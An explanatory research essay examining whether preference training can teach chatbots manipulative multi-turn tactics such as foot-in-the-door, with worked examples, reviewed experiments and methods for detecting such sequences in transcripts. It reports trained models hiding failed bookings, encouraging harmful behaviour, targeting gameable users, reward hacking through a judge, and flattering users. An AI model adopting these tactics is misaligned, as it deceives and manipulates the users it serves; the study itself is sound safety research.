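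In the two-turn example, the small request loses 0.05 at turn 1 and gains 0.075 at turn 2. If a rater adds more than two thirds of that later gain to the first rating, the small request becomes the better choice. This is the same threshold as for γ, because the rater is doing the discounting that the training method leaves out.

Users are unlikely to do this because they don't know the chatbot is about to sell them something, but an annotator whose guidelines come from a sales department might prefer the phone request because it "builds commitment". A reward model trained on those judgments could then score small requests higher in conversations no annotator has read.

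But a rater who can see where a set-up is leading can mark it down. MONA depends on this, because it is meant to let the model learn only plans that the overseer understands and thinks are good. Raters can also be wrong about what works. If they reward small requests that don't make anyone more likely to agree, the model will learn a sequence that looks like a persuasion tactic but fails to persuade.

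Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to make a step look promising to the rater. They also found that harmful strategies return when approval depends on outcomes. In their experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and a second step accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. Nationality always predicted the right answer in the data, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. When the researchers scored each rewrite by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the model learned to describe applicants more or less favourably according to their nationality, and the frozen copy responded to the tone.

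A simple experiment would show whether raters look ahead in ordinary chatbot training. One group would judge the phone request after being told that the conversation ends there, and another after being told that the chatbot will later offer a paid programme. If both groups give the same ratings, foresight isn't affecting how they rate.

### Choosing between versions of a model

Besides the rule that updates the model, training includes the developer's choices about which data to keep and which version to release, and those choices may depend on how conversations turned out.

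In the standard treatment of this problem, Krueger and colleagues introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for cases in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict. An incentive to change readers is *present* if doing so would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner can learn to act on it.

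They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives the learner's reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. Cooperating is like making the small request, because it loses a little at first and gains more later. A learner with γ = 0 should always defect, and such learners almost always did when trained in the ordinary way. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each learner's update rule was still myopic.

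Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, failed even without selection between learners. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, so cooperation looks no worse than defection. The learner in this test had no access to its previous move. A chatbot can read its earlier turns, so it should be less prone to this mistake within a conversation. It may be more prone to it across conversations if it can't read its earlier conversations with the same user.

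Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The simulation guaranteed that recommendations would change readers, so it shows only that selection can speed up such changes.

A chatbot developer does something similar by training several versions myopically and releasing the one that keeps the most users. If small requests make users more likely to return, a version that happens to make more of them is more likely to be released. But this selection is crude. Suppose one version makes the small request in 10% of conversations and another in 30%, and the large proposal always follows. Their average totals in the two-turn example differ by only 0.005 thumbs up. The developer would need nearly 150,000 conversations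 with each version for that difference to reach twice its standard error, and many other differences between the versions would probably matter more.

Krueger and colleagues suggest a remedy called *context swapping*, in which learners rotate between environments, so each one inherits the effects of another's actions. A developer could also use it as a test by moving users between chatbot versions from one session to the next. If a version's advantage disappears, it probably came from what that version had done to its users earlier. Context swapping mostly worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation.

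### Keeping the conversations that ended well

Filtering can have a larger effect. Suppose a developer keeps only conversations whose second turn received a thumbs up, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process with the new model. Half of the conversations begin with a small request, and the large proposal always follows. The filter keeps 62.5% of the conversations with a small request and 55% of the others, so each round multiplies the odds of the small request by the same number:

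odds after n rounds = starting odds × (0.625 / 0.55)ⁿ

After ten rounds, the odds have risen from 1 to about 3.6, and the share of conversations with a small request has risen from 50% to about 78%. A request that starts in 1% of conversations reaches only 3.5% after ten rounds and needs about 36 rounds to reach half.

Imitating the whole conversation makes the model more likely to make the small request. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on agents that carry out tasks, describes the usual procedure, which is to keep the best sequences and train on every step in them. This is closely related to reinforcement learning, though the developer may think of it as copying good examples. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that training on a model's own correct answers approximates a standard reinforcement learning update. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that training on successful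 examples raises a lower bound on the success rate that reinforcement learning is designed to maximise.

In one respect, filtering on the last rating favours the small request more than full-return training does, because it ignores the 0.05 lost at turn 1. When the model followed only one small request in 20 with the proposal, full-return training made the request rarer. This filter would still make it slightly more common, since it would keep 55.4% of conversations with the small request and 55% of those without it. If the developer required a thumbs up at both turns, the small request would still become more common, but its share after ten rounds would be 63% instead of 78%.

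Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of this result. They study models that train on outputs users have picked from several candidates, as happens when people choose their favourite image and it ends up in a public dataset. With many candidates, the probability of an output x changes in each round as follows:

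new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / average of e^r

Here r(x) is how much users like the output. In the conversation example, the chance of passing the filter replaces e^r(x). Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeating the process raises the expected reward to the highest level the first model could reach, while lower-scoring outputs disappear. After t rounds, the result is the same as ordinary preference training with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model, so the penalty weakens with each round.

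However, developers rarely train only on the latest filtered data, and adding other data slows the change considerably. If half of the training data in every round came from the original model, the small request would level off at about 53%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in reference data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best-fitting model, although the expected reward still rises above its starting level.

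*CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, describes another common arrangement. Each round restarts from the same base model and trains on the successful examples from all rounds so far. If a chatbot developer did this with equal amounts of data from each round, the small request would reach about 59% after ten rounds.

The calculations also assume that users stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses what happens when people's preferences change along with the model, and identifies preference drift and a loss of diversity as risks. Users who constantly get small requests might stop minding them, which would speed up the process. They might also learn to recognise what comes next, and that would stop it.

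A developer who retrains on all logged conversations may still be filtering them unintentionally. Users who liked how a conversation ended may come back and have more conversations, so their logs will make up more of the data. Without this effect, retraining on every log wouldn't favour the small request, though Kenton and colleagues warned in 2021 that models could become more confident in their own outputs as those outputs entered later training data.

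The developer could easily test whether the filter is responsible by training one model on conversations that ended with a thumbs up and another on the same number of conversations chosen at random. If small requests become more common only in the first model, selecting for later approval caused the increase.

### Styles learned from sales scripts

Language models learn from text that includes sales scripts and persuasion manuals, so they can already use tactics such as foot-in-the-door before preference training. If users like warm, confident advice, preference training may strengthen a style that includes a tactic's whole sequence of steps, even if users rated only isolated examples of that style.

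Farquhar and colleagues point out that myopic training often produces behaviour that is coherent over longer periods. Language models first learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. They could likewise produce a coherent sequence of persuasive moves because those moves occur together in the text they learned from.

An accident in the loan experiment suggests that a model's existing tendencies can matter more than its reward. Farquhar and colleagues meant to penalise rewrites that mentioned nationality, but in one run they reversed the sign by mistake and rewarded them. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still conveyed nationality indirectly instead of mentioning it openly. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this determined which behaviours it tried.

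Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviours learned in training on some topics consistently spread to related topics, and often to quite different kinds of conversation. But that doesn't show that users' approval of a friendly tone would also teach a model a sales technique. Models are trained on a great deal of writing by doctors and teachers, who are just as warm and confident as salespeople, and whose style may better match what users like.

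To find out, a developer could train a model only on ratings of first replies, so that no pay-off turn is rated, and then see how it behaves in longer conversations. If foot-in-the-door sequences still became more common than in the original model, they would have to come from what the model had already learned. This conclusion would hold only if the increase were larger than one would expect from small requests and large proposals becoming more common separately.

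### Planning that training does not reward

A capable model might also plan a sequence instead of copying one. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce a model that thinks only one step ahead. Suppose a perfectly informed rater scores each reply by the total approval it will lead to. In the two-turn example, the small request would get 1.275 and the plain reply 1.25. Myopic training on these scores would favor the small request, just as full-return training would on the original ratings. To predict the scores well, the model would have to work out what each reply leads to.

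Ngo's argument is strongest when raters judge replies by their consequences. It applies less when a user rates a reply highly just because they like its tip about phones, since predicting that rating doesn't require predicting later turns. Even if models may plan, defenders of myopic training can still prefer it because a harmful plan would have to win approval at every step.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a model trained with MONA could still reward hack over multiple turns, since MONA "just removes the incentive from RL to do so". Citing Ngo, they add that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue multi-turn strategies that training doesn't directly encourage. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger likewise think that myopic training may lead to myopic thinking but isn't enough to ensure it.

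A chatbot can also acquire planning skills from a different part of its training. *CUA-Master* ends with reinforcement learning on the results of whole computer tasks, partly to improve decisions over long sequences of actions. Later myopic training on user ratings wouldn't necessarily remove such skills. A company could then instruct the model to sell sleep programmes, and the model might work out for itself that asking about the phone first would help.

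But a model that can plan still needs some reason to use a plan. Myopic training doesn't reward such plans, and it can also penalize them. If the small request lowers approval by 0.05, training will make it less common whether or not the model planned it. A planned set-up is therefore most likely to persist if users don't mind it, or if it appears only in situations that training rarely covers, such as conversations in which the chatbot has instructions to sell.

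### Which routes select for the sequence

The routes differ in whether later compliance is what makes the small request more common, and some select for only half of the sequence.

| Route | Why the small request becomes more common | Why the large proposal becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| Users like the request anyway | Its own approval | Its own approval, which the request may increase |
| The model uses existing agreements | No reason from this route | Better ratings after an agreement |
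| Raters look ahead | Raters expect it to help later | Its own approval |
| Developers select by outcome | It leads to better outcomes | It earns approval after the request |
| The model has learned a sales style | It belongs to a style that users like | It belongs to the same style |

Only selection by outcome can favour the whole sequence for its actual effect on people. Raters who look ahead also favour the whole sequence, but they judge it by the effect they expect, and they may be wrong. When the model learns to use existing agreements, training favours only the turn that uses them. The sequence is a by-product when users like the request anyway or the model has learned a sales style. A sequence that the model plans for itself is also a by-product, unless ratings or filtering then make it more common.

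## What training experiments and deployed chatbots show

No published study has tested whether training teaches chatbots the foot-in-the-door technique. The closest experiments trained chatbots on ratings that the chatbots' earlier replies could influence, and the results support some steps of the argument better than others. Chatbots in public use provide weaker evidence, because companies rarely explain what data they trained them on.

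### Training on simulated thumbs

In the most relevant experiments, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four kinds of conversation, using feedback from users simulated by other language models.

| Conversation | Replies by the model | What the simulated user rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Support for a harmful plan, such as overspending | To encourage the plan |
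| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree with even extreme views |
| Advice about a risky action | Up to 2 | Replies that came after the user had enjoyed the action | To leave out the risks |
| Booking | Up to 2 | Replies that didn't mention a failed booking | To hide the failure |

The simulated user rated every reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues ranked the conversations by these ratings, treated the top sixteenth as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They trained the model on both groups with KTO, then repeated the process with the new model until the ratings stopped rising.

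Learning from simulated ratings was easier than learning from real users, who rate only a few replies. Each simulated rating was also an average over all the scores the simulated user might have given, which removed some noise.

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all settings, though it sometimes gave bad advice about risky actions. After training, it encouraged violence, drug use and theft in the therapy conversations. On the most dangerous therapy topics, the rate of harmful replies to users who would approve of them reached 100%. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

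The way two-reply conversations were scored matters for multi-step tactics. One appendix describes the score as the sum of the two ratings and another as their average. Either way, both replies received the same label, so a high second rating could make the first reply a positive example. This was full-return training, although it also credited the second reply with the first one's rating.

### Advice that changes a later rating

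In the conversations about risky actions, a simulated user might ask whether online bingo is a safe way to relax or could lead to a gambling problem. After the chatbot replied, another language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and a random draw based on that estimate determined whether he did. The user then told the chatbot what he had decided and how he felt about it, and the chatbot replied again.

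Users who took the risky action always had a good experience. The model that rated replies was told to treat the user as emotional and to base its ratings on his feelings. The first reply could therefore raise the second rating by changing what the user did in between. The trained model learned to leave out the action's drawbacks, and many more users took it.

This is the best available evidence for the fourth premise, that training can reinforce an early step because of later approval. But the simulated users disliked replies that refused to engage with them, so an encouraging answer might have earned a higher rating at the first turn too, and the later rating may not have been the cause. Testing this would require training a second model using only each reply's own rating. Williams and colleagues report no such comparison.

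In the booking conversations, a user asked for tickets and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give low ratings if the model admitted the error. The trained model learned to pretend the booking had worked, talk the user out of the trip, or ask for more details as though nothing had gone wrong.

Pretending that the booking had worked earned a good rating immediately, so myopic training could also have taught it. Asking for more details is closer to a multi-step tactic because it postpones the bad news. But the model gave at most two replies, so it could postpone the news until the conversation was over and never face the user's reaction. The model was also told that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, which helped it find this behaviour.

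Neither case is an example of the foot-in-the-door tactic. The user who asks about bingo has only one thing to agree to, and agreeing makes him happier without making him more willing to agree to anything else. In the booking conversations, the model gains by hiding a fact, whether or not the user agrees to anything. This resembles staged disclosure, but the model never reveals the fact and makes no later request that depends on it. A test of foot-in-the-door would need a second, larger request and a simulated user whose response to it depended on having agreed to the first.

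A small request would also be much harder for the training to detect than a lie that turns a bad rating into a good one, because its effect on scores would be much smaller. With the usual settings, each round used 160 conversations per environment, which gave ten positive and ten negative examples. Suppose a fifth of the conversations contain a small request, which raises their scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the request would appear in about 2.3 of the ten positive examples and 1.7 of the ten negative ones, but chance alone would typically shift each count by more than one.

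### Longer conversations

Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm over ten steps, but their method was unstable and may have been too weak to learn from long conversations. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether long conversations are safe.

Because the whole conversation gets one label, the other replies add noise to any estimate of a single reply's effect. If ratings vary independently from reply to reply, detecting that effect in a ten-reply conversation takes about ten times as many conversations as in a one-reply conversation. This would be a problem for a small request that the chatbot makes once, but not for flattery in every reply, because the flattery's effects add up.

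Williams and colleagues also trained models to imitate only the best conversations, without using the worst ones as negative examples. The models learned similar harmful behaviours, though more slowly and less reliably, so the behaviours didn't depend on KTO.

### Learning about the user from the conversation

In one experiment, the model could learn about each simulated therapy user only from the conversation, and every user started with the same kind of message. Half of the users were *gameable*, meaning that the model could get positive feedback from them by behaving harmfully. The trained model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

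The model had therefore learned to use what a user said later in the conversation. A sequential tactic would also require asking questions to find out whether a user was gameable. The model may not have learned to do this, since a user's second message could reveal it without any prompting.

These errors would matter more if gameable users were rare. If only 2% of users were gameable and the error rates stayed the same, 7% of the harmful conversations would be with gameable users. A model trained on that population would probably become more cautious. When the model did learn to target a 2% minority, it had background notes describing each user's character.

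In another version, the notes listed red as the favourite colour of gameable users and blue as that of the others, and the model learned to tell them apart even faster than when the notes called some users gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. If a model can learn to adjust its behaviour to an irrelevant detail like favourite colour, it can probably also learn to adjust to whether a user has just agreed to something, as long as that predicts high ratings.

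The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. In one case, it planned to validate the beliefs of a man addicted to methamphetamine "to keep him coming back to therapy". Each training conversation had only one reply and no reward for a return visit, so the model can't have learned this apparent long-term strategy from later visits.

Williams and colleagues call such passages motivated reasoning because the models usually found some justification for whatever training had rewarded. The instructions also told the model to keep explaining why it wanted each goal, which may have encouraged it to invent deeper motives. So a written plan like this is weak evidence that a model is carrying out a sequence of steps.

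### A reward averaged over four replies

The counselling experiments by Baldo and colleagues used a different kind of rater, a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences between replies. The policy was therefore rewarded for replies the model predicted an outside expert would prefer, rather than for the patient's approval. A patient's agreement would help only if the reward model gave higher scores to transcripts that showed it.

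In the main runs, where the model wrote a single reply, the reward kept rising while the quality of counselling eventually fell. The researchers measured quality with MindEval, a test in which a judge rates ten-turn conversations from 1 to 6. The score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. The sharpest drop was in how natural the replies sounded, from 3.29 at the peak to an average of 2.52 late in training.

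When Baldo and colleagues trained on up to four replies with an averaged reward, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. They had thought this training might reduce the problem, because the reward model's input would now include the policy's repetitive replies from earlier in the conversation, and it could give later ones lower scores.

Another language model reviewed the training conversations from this run and identified 13 bad habits in the counsellor. These included asking several questions at once, offering either-or choices, praising patients for agreeing to something minor, and ending conversations by routinely asking whether there was anything else to discuss.

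None of these habits seems to depend on the order of moves. Stacked questions and either-or choices also appeared when the model wrote only one reply, with no later score to reward them. They probably earned high scores on their own, and averaging over four replies rewarded them more than once.

However, the reviewer was unlikely to find an order-dependent tactic, because its instructions required that a judge be able to recognise each habit from one reply and the conversation before it. It could have noticed a reply that exploited an earlier agreement, but it couldn't have listed a sensible small request as a bad habit on the basis of what the counsellor asked for two turns later.

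Some of the habits could still make a small request more effective. In single-reply training, the model learned to assure people that an exercise wouldn't be a burden and that they didn't have to do it perfectly. In one sample reply to someone who had become irritated with a family member, it asked for "one small thing you'd be willing to try" and suggested pausing for three seconds before reacting.

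A good counsellor might say the same thing, and one example can't show that training made such requests more common. But the example fits the possibility that single-reply ratings favour small requests for their own sake.

Other multi-turn experiments come closer in some ways to a sequence of persuasion tactics. The early questions in Jiang and colleagues' negotiation games probably helped the model by giving it information, but nobody tested whether answering them also made the other side more willing to agree. Qian and colleagues' model tried to change a simulated user's attitude, but they didn't check whether the order of its arguments mattered.

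### What a simulated user can teach

Training can teach only tactics that work on whoever is responding to the model. If a simulated user is no more willing to accept a large request after a small one, making the small request first brings no extra reward, even if the method credits early turns for later results. If the simulated user is too easily influenced, the model may learn a tactic that fails on people.

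*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* shows how much the result depends on the simulator's design. The basic simulated housewives barely responded to the soap survey, but the researchers also tested versions with extra modules. One tracked emotions, another had characters imagine past or future events, and a third had them reflect on their own personality and on what other people might think.

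The table shows how many people agreed to the home visit. The last column applies the earlier two-turn example to each result. It assumes that the small request lowers approval by 5 percentage points at the first turn, that agreeing to the large request raises approval by 50 points at the second turn, and that training counts both ratings in full. A positive number means training would favour the small request.

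| Who answered | Heard only the large request | Answered the soap questions first | Net gain in thumbs up per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants, 1966 | 22.2% | 52.8% | +0.10 |
| Basic characters | 2.8% | 8.3% | −0.02 |
| With emotions | 2.8% | 5.6% | −0.04 |
| With imagined events | 5.6% | 27.8% | +0.06 |
| With self-reflection | 8.8% | 33.3% | +0.07 |
| With the full set of modules | 5.6% | 55.6% | +0.20 |

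The same training method would discourage foot-in-the-door with some of these simulated users and encourage it with others. In the full version, answering the questions raised agreement by 50 percentage points, compared with 31 among the human participants. A model trained on these characters might therefore learn to rely on small requests more than their effect on real users justifies.

Door-in-the-face also worked on the full version, perhaps too well. The researchers selected 29 characters who had refused, in each of ten trials, to let two people search their homes for an hour. They then asked these characters to let in six people for two hours, and repeated the smaller request to those who refused. This time 17 of the 29 agreed to it. Some of the characters' written thoughts mentioned guilt about the first refusal, while others mentioned gratitude for the concession. Language models have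 probably been trained on a good deal of text about both explanations, so we can't use these thoughts to determine which one is right about people.

Cognitive dissonance was harder to simulate. In the original experiment, people who were paid $1 to tell someone that a boring task was fun later rated the task as more enjoyable than people who were paid $20. None of the simulated versions reproduced this at first. The researchers then let the characters choose ways to relieve their discomfort and told them that an activity is worthwhile only if it is meaningful or pays reasonably well. After these changes, the versions with self-reflection showed a similar pattern.

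Adjusting a simulator until it reproduces a famous experiment is risky if the experiment is unreliable. The 39-laboratory replication, for instance, didn't find the effect of free choice that dissonance theory predicts. A simulator built to follow the theory could therefore respond in ways that real people don't.

Williams and colleagues also wrote their simulated users' weaknesses into the instructions. For example, a gameable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending. They acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic, but they aimed to show what training can produce when such users exist, not how common the problem is. A developer could use the same approach to study foot-in-the-door by giving the simulated user a desire to be consistent. This would test whether training finds and reinforces the sequence, but would assume that people respond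 to it.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs signal

Studying deployed chatbots avoids the problems of simulated users, but the conversations and training details are mostly private. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest case of a company linking a change in a model's behaviour to user ratings.

OpenAI's statements about the thumbs signal make it likely that ratings contributed, but not how much. The update included other changes, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without that signal. It also didn't say whether a thumbs up affected only the reply that received it or earlier replies as well.

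Excessive agreement doesn't require a planned sequence of replies either. A model can flatter the user in one reply after another, with each reply earning approval on its own. OpenAI's remark that it had not fully accounted for how interactions evolve over time is about what happens to users over longer periods. It doesn't mean that the model had learned to prepare users for later requests.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its model release notes (OpenAI, 2026), so outsiders can no longer observe how ordinary ChatGPT users respond to the model.

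### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Companion apps have a stronger reason to reward what happens later in a conversation. Williams and colleagues cite Chai Research, which in 2023 described training its chatbots on engagement. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback.

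In one case, a man who had been talking to a Chai chatbot died by suicide. Williams and colleagues think the published screenshots are consistent with the behaviour of their own trained models, and that a conflict between engagement training and safety training could have produced it. They infer this from how the messages look, which doesn't establish what caused the chatbot's replies, and the order of the messages may not have mattered.

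In principle, though, rewarding engagement is better suited to teaching a sequence of replies than rewarding a thumbs up on one reply. Whether someone returns tomorrow depends on the whole conversation, so a developer who rewards return visits has to decide which replies to credit. If the developer credits all of them, the model could become more likely to ask early questions that make the user more willing to confide later. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to know how the company assigns the reward and compare models trained with and without that reward.

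Ratings and engagement can push a model in different directions when a user says goodbye. Meta AI users gave "love" reactions to pleasant farewells, so training on those reactions would encourage a chatbot to let people go. A companion app that used message counts as the reward would instead favor replies that ask one more question or make the user feel guilty about leaving.

Making someone feel guilty for saying goodbye can work the first time they talk to the app, so such a reply isn't necessarily part of a sequence. It would be a sequential tactic if earlier moves, such as drawing out the person's secrets, made them less willing to leave when the chatbot asked them to stay. No known study shows that a companion app learned this from ratings.

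The counselling experiments show that small differences in training can change how a model ends a conversation. The four-reply run by Baldo and colleagues produced routine closing questions. A later single-reply run used a reward model retrained on examples of the first reward model's mistakes, and the policy learned curt endings such as "Night." and "Talk soon." Neither run rewarded engagement, so a clinging or abrupt goodbye alone doesn't show what a company was optimising for.

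### "If you want" endings

ChatGPT's tendency to end answers with another offer looks more like the first step of a sequence. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, OpenAI announced in its release notes a March 2026 update that would reduce endings such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe". Some users had complained that these offers were annoying and meant to increase engagement.

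OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 3, 2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.2 Instant on four requests. Both models ended their answers about archery, baseball and dating by asking for more information or offering to continue. Neither did so after the fourth request, which was for a poem. After its answer about baseball signings, GPT-5.3 offered to explain why the offseason had "felt quieter than expected", which it called an interesting sign of what would come next.

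An offer like this asks the user to agree to something very small. If agreeing made the user more willing to accept something larger later, the offer would be the set-up turn of a foot-in-the-door sequence. However, the examples contain no larger request, and offering relevant information is often simply helpful.

The teasers come closer to staged disclosure. A model that offers three surprising facts without stating them is withholding information until the user asks. The user only has to send another message, so this is a very mild form of the tactic. It would matter more if the model withheld something the user needed to make a decision.

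The cause of the endings is unknown. Raters may have liked offers of further help, or OpenAI may have rewarded longer conversations. The endings could also have come from example answers or from the model's instructions. The launch post doesn't explain them. It says that GPT-5.3 Instant reflects user feedback, but that could mean complaints and surveys as well as ratings used in training.

If ratings did cause these closing offers, the complaints about them wouldn't be surprising. A rater may like an offer at the end of one answer without realising that the model will put one at the end of nearly every answer. Baldo and colleagues saw something similar in their single-reply experiment, where the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One "Okay" is fine, and someone judging a single reply can't see how often the model uses it in other replies.

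The dating example in the OpenAI post also shows that a chatbot can return to something from outside the current exchange. The user asked only why he couldn't find love in San Francisco, but GPT-5.3's answer mentioned his upcoming move to New York, presumably drawing on an earlier conversation or saved information.

Chartrand and colleagues found that a second request from the same person backfired when made immediately but worked when made two days later. A chatbot with memory can wait two days before making its second request. If training credits ratings only within a conversation, it can't reward a small request for leading the user to agree to another one in a later conversation, but a reward for keeping users over several days could.

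## How to find sequential tactics in transcripts

Researchers reading transcripts can easily spot an offer at the end of a chatbot's answer, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the offer prepares the user for a larger request. They have to find out whether small requests come before large ones more often than by chance, whether the small request makes people more likely to agree to the large one, and whether training made the pattern more common.

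Counting moves in transcripts shows only whether a pattern occurs, such as a small request followed by a larger one. A chatbot might have copied that order from sales scripts without persuading anyone, or the order might work on users even though training never rewarded it. A researcher has to run an experiment that removes the small request to show that it persuades people, and needs copies of the model from before and after training to show that training is responsible.

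### Recording the requests

Coders should record plain facts about every request and look for patterns afterwards. If they are only asked whether each reply is manipulative, they will miss foot-in-the-door, because the advice about the phone was harmless on its own. The table lists these facts for a version of the sleep conversation. Size runs from 1, for something that takes minutes and costs nothing, to 3, for something that requires money or weeks of effort.

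| Turn | Request | Size | Topic | Answer | Cost or fact first revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leave the phone in another room tonight | 1 | Sleep | Yes | None |
| 6 | Join a twelve-week programme | 3 | Sleep | Yes | $40 price |
| 7 | Confirm the payment | 3 | Sleep | Yes | $15 registration fee |

Each tactic produces a different pattern in the transcript. Turns 2 and 6 fit foot-in-the-door, and the fee revealed late, at turn 7, fits low-balling. Door-in-the-face would appear as a refusal followed by a smaller request. Staged disclosure would appear as a late entry in the last column or a series of increasingly personal questions.

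Coders should rate the size of a request before they see the user's answer. Otherwise they may call a request large because the user refused it. They should also note whether the user asked for the recommendation. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) applies this distinction to 630 simulated conversations. If the man had asked for a sleep programme at the start, the phone advice would be less likely to have led to the sale.

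People probably find it easier to agree on whether someone asked a question than on whether a reply was manipulative. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two team members labeled 100 chatbot replies for manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 for labels such as "question about change" in addiction therapy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the coders in the therapy study had more training and the 0.88 is for broad categories.

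Raters also seem to agree more when they judge a narrower situation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), raters looked only at how companion apps replied when users said goodbye, and their agreement was at least 0.91 on a similar scale for every app.

### Whether large requests follow small ones

Lag-sequential analysis counts how often one kind of move follows another and compares that count with the number expected by chance. *Modeling Temporal Interaction Dynamics in Organizational Settings* gives the example of testing whether questions in a team meeting trigger new ideas. Lag 1 refers to the next statement, and lag 2 to the one after that.

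Suppose a pushy health chatbot gives 21 replies in one conversation. With S for a small request, L for a large one and N for neither, the replies are:

N S L N N S L N N N S L N S N N L N N N N

Of the 20 steps from one reply to the next, four start from a small request and four end in a large one. Three steps go from a small request to a large one, whereas a random order would produce about 4 × 4 / 20 = 0.8. A large request follows 75% of the small ones, although large requests make up only 20% of next replies.

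The usual test statistic is the adjusted residual, for which *Cognitive Differences and the Coding Analysis of the Interaction Behavior Patterns* gives this formula:

z = (x − m) / √(m(1 − p_S)(1 − p_L))

Here x is the observed count, m is the expected count, p_S is the share of steps that start from a small request, and p_L is the share that end in a large one. In the example, z = 2.2 / √(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 3.1. Researchers usually treat a z above 1.96 as significant, as in *Lag sequential analysis of offensive efficiency in women's wheelchair basketball*.

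However, this transcript is too short for the formula. Under the formula, a z of 3.1 or more extreme would occur by chance about once in 500 cases, but an exact calculation gives about once in 75. Gosens and colleagues excluded any pair of moves with an expected count of five or less. At the rates in the example, exceeding that threshold takes more than 125 steps. If small requests appeared in 10% of replies and large ones in only 1%, it would take more than 5,000 steps, which a popular chatbot's logs could easily supply.

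Looking only at the next reply would also miss the original sleep conversation, where a discussion of caffeine separates the two requests. In the example, the fourth small request comes three replies before a large one. Researchers can check longer lags, but each extra test adds a chance of a false result. Testing ten pairs of moves at five lags means 50 tests, and two or three would probably look significant by chance. *Systematic observation of participatory interaction in university lectures* recommends limiting both the moves and the lags.

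Combining different kinds of conversation can make unrelated requests look connected. Suppose half of all conversations are about shopping, and 60% of these contain a small request and 30% a large one. The other half are about homework, and 20% of these contain a small request and 2% a large one. Even if the two requests are unrelated within each topic, a large request will appear in 23% of all conversations with a small one and in 11% of those without. Large requests may also tend to come late in a conversation, regardless of what came before. The analysis therefore has to compare conversations on the same topic and at the same stage.

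The study of emotional-support chatbots by Zhan and colleagues is essentially an analysis at lag 1. Chatbots give advice in most of their replies, so advice would often follow advice by chance. The researchers therefore also measured how often a move appeared when the previous reply did not contain it. Whether the previous reply contained the move made a large difference for the models but little for human supporters. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same score for both. Software that only checks whether replies resemble each other could therefore miss a repeated move, and would be even less likely to find a small request followed by a large one.

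### Whether the small request causes the agreement

Logs are misleading about causes because agreeable people tend to accept both a small request and a later, larger one, just as generous users tend to give repeated thumbs up. If half of all users accept 80% of requests and the other half accept 20%, then 68% of people who accept the small request will also accept the large one, compared with 32% of those who refuse it, even if the small request has no effect.

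It is fairer to compare everyone who got the small request with everyone who didn't, but the chatbot may make small requests mostly to users who already seem keen. A developer can correct for this to some extent because the model picks its replies partly at random. The developer can generate, say, 50 replies at the same point in a conversation to estimate how likely the model was to make a small request there, then compare users for whom that probability was about the same. This doesn't help when the model nearly always or almost never makes the request.

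Randomized replay avoids the problem. A researcher takes a saved conversation, stops it just before the small request, and randomly assigns each participant to one of two continuations. Half get the original request, and the others get a neutral reply that is just as long, friendly and useful but asks for nothing, such as an explanation of how phones disturb sleep. Both versions end with the same large proposal, word for word.

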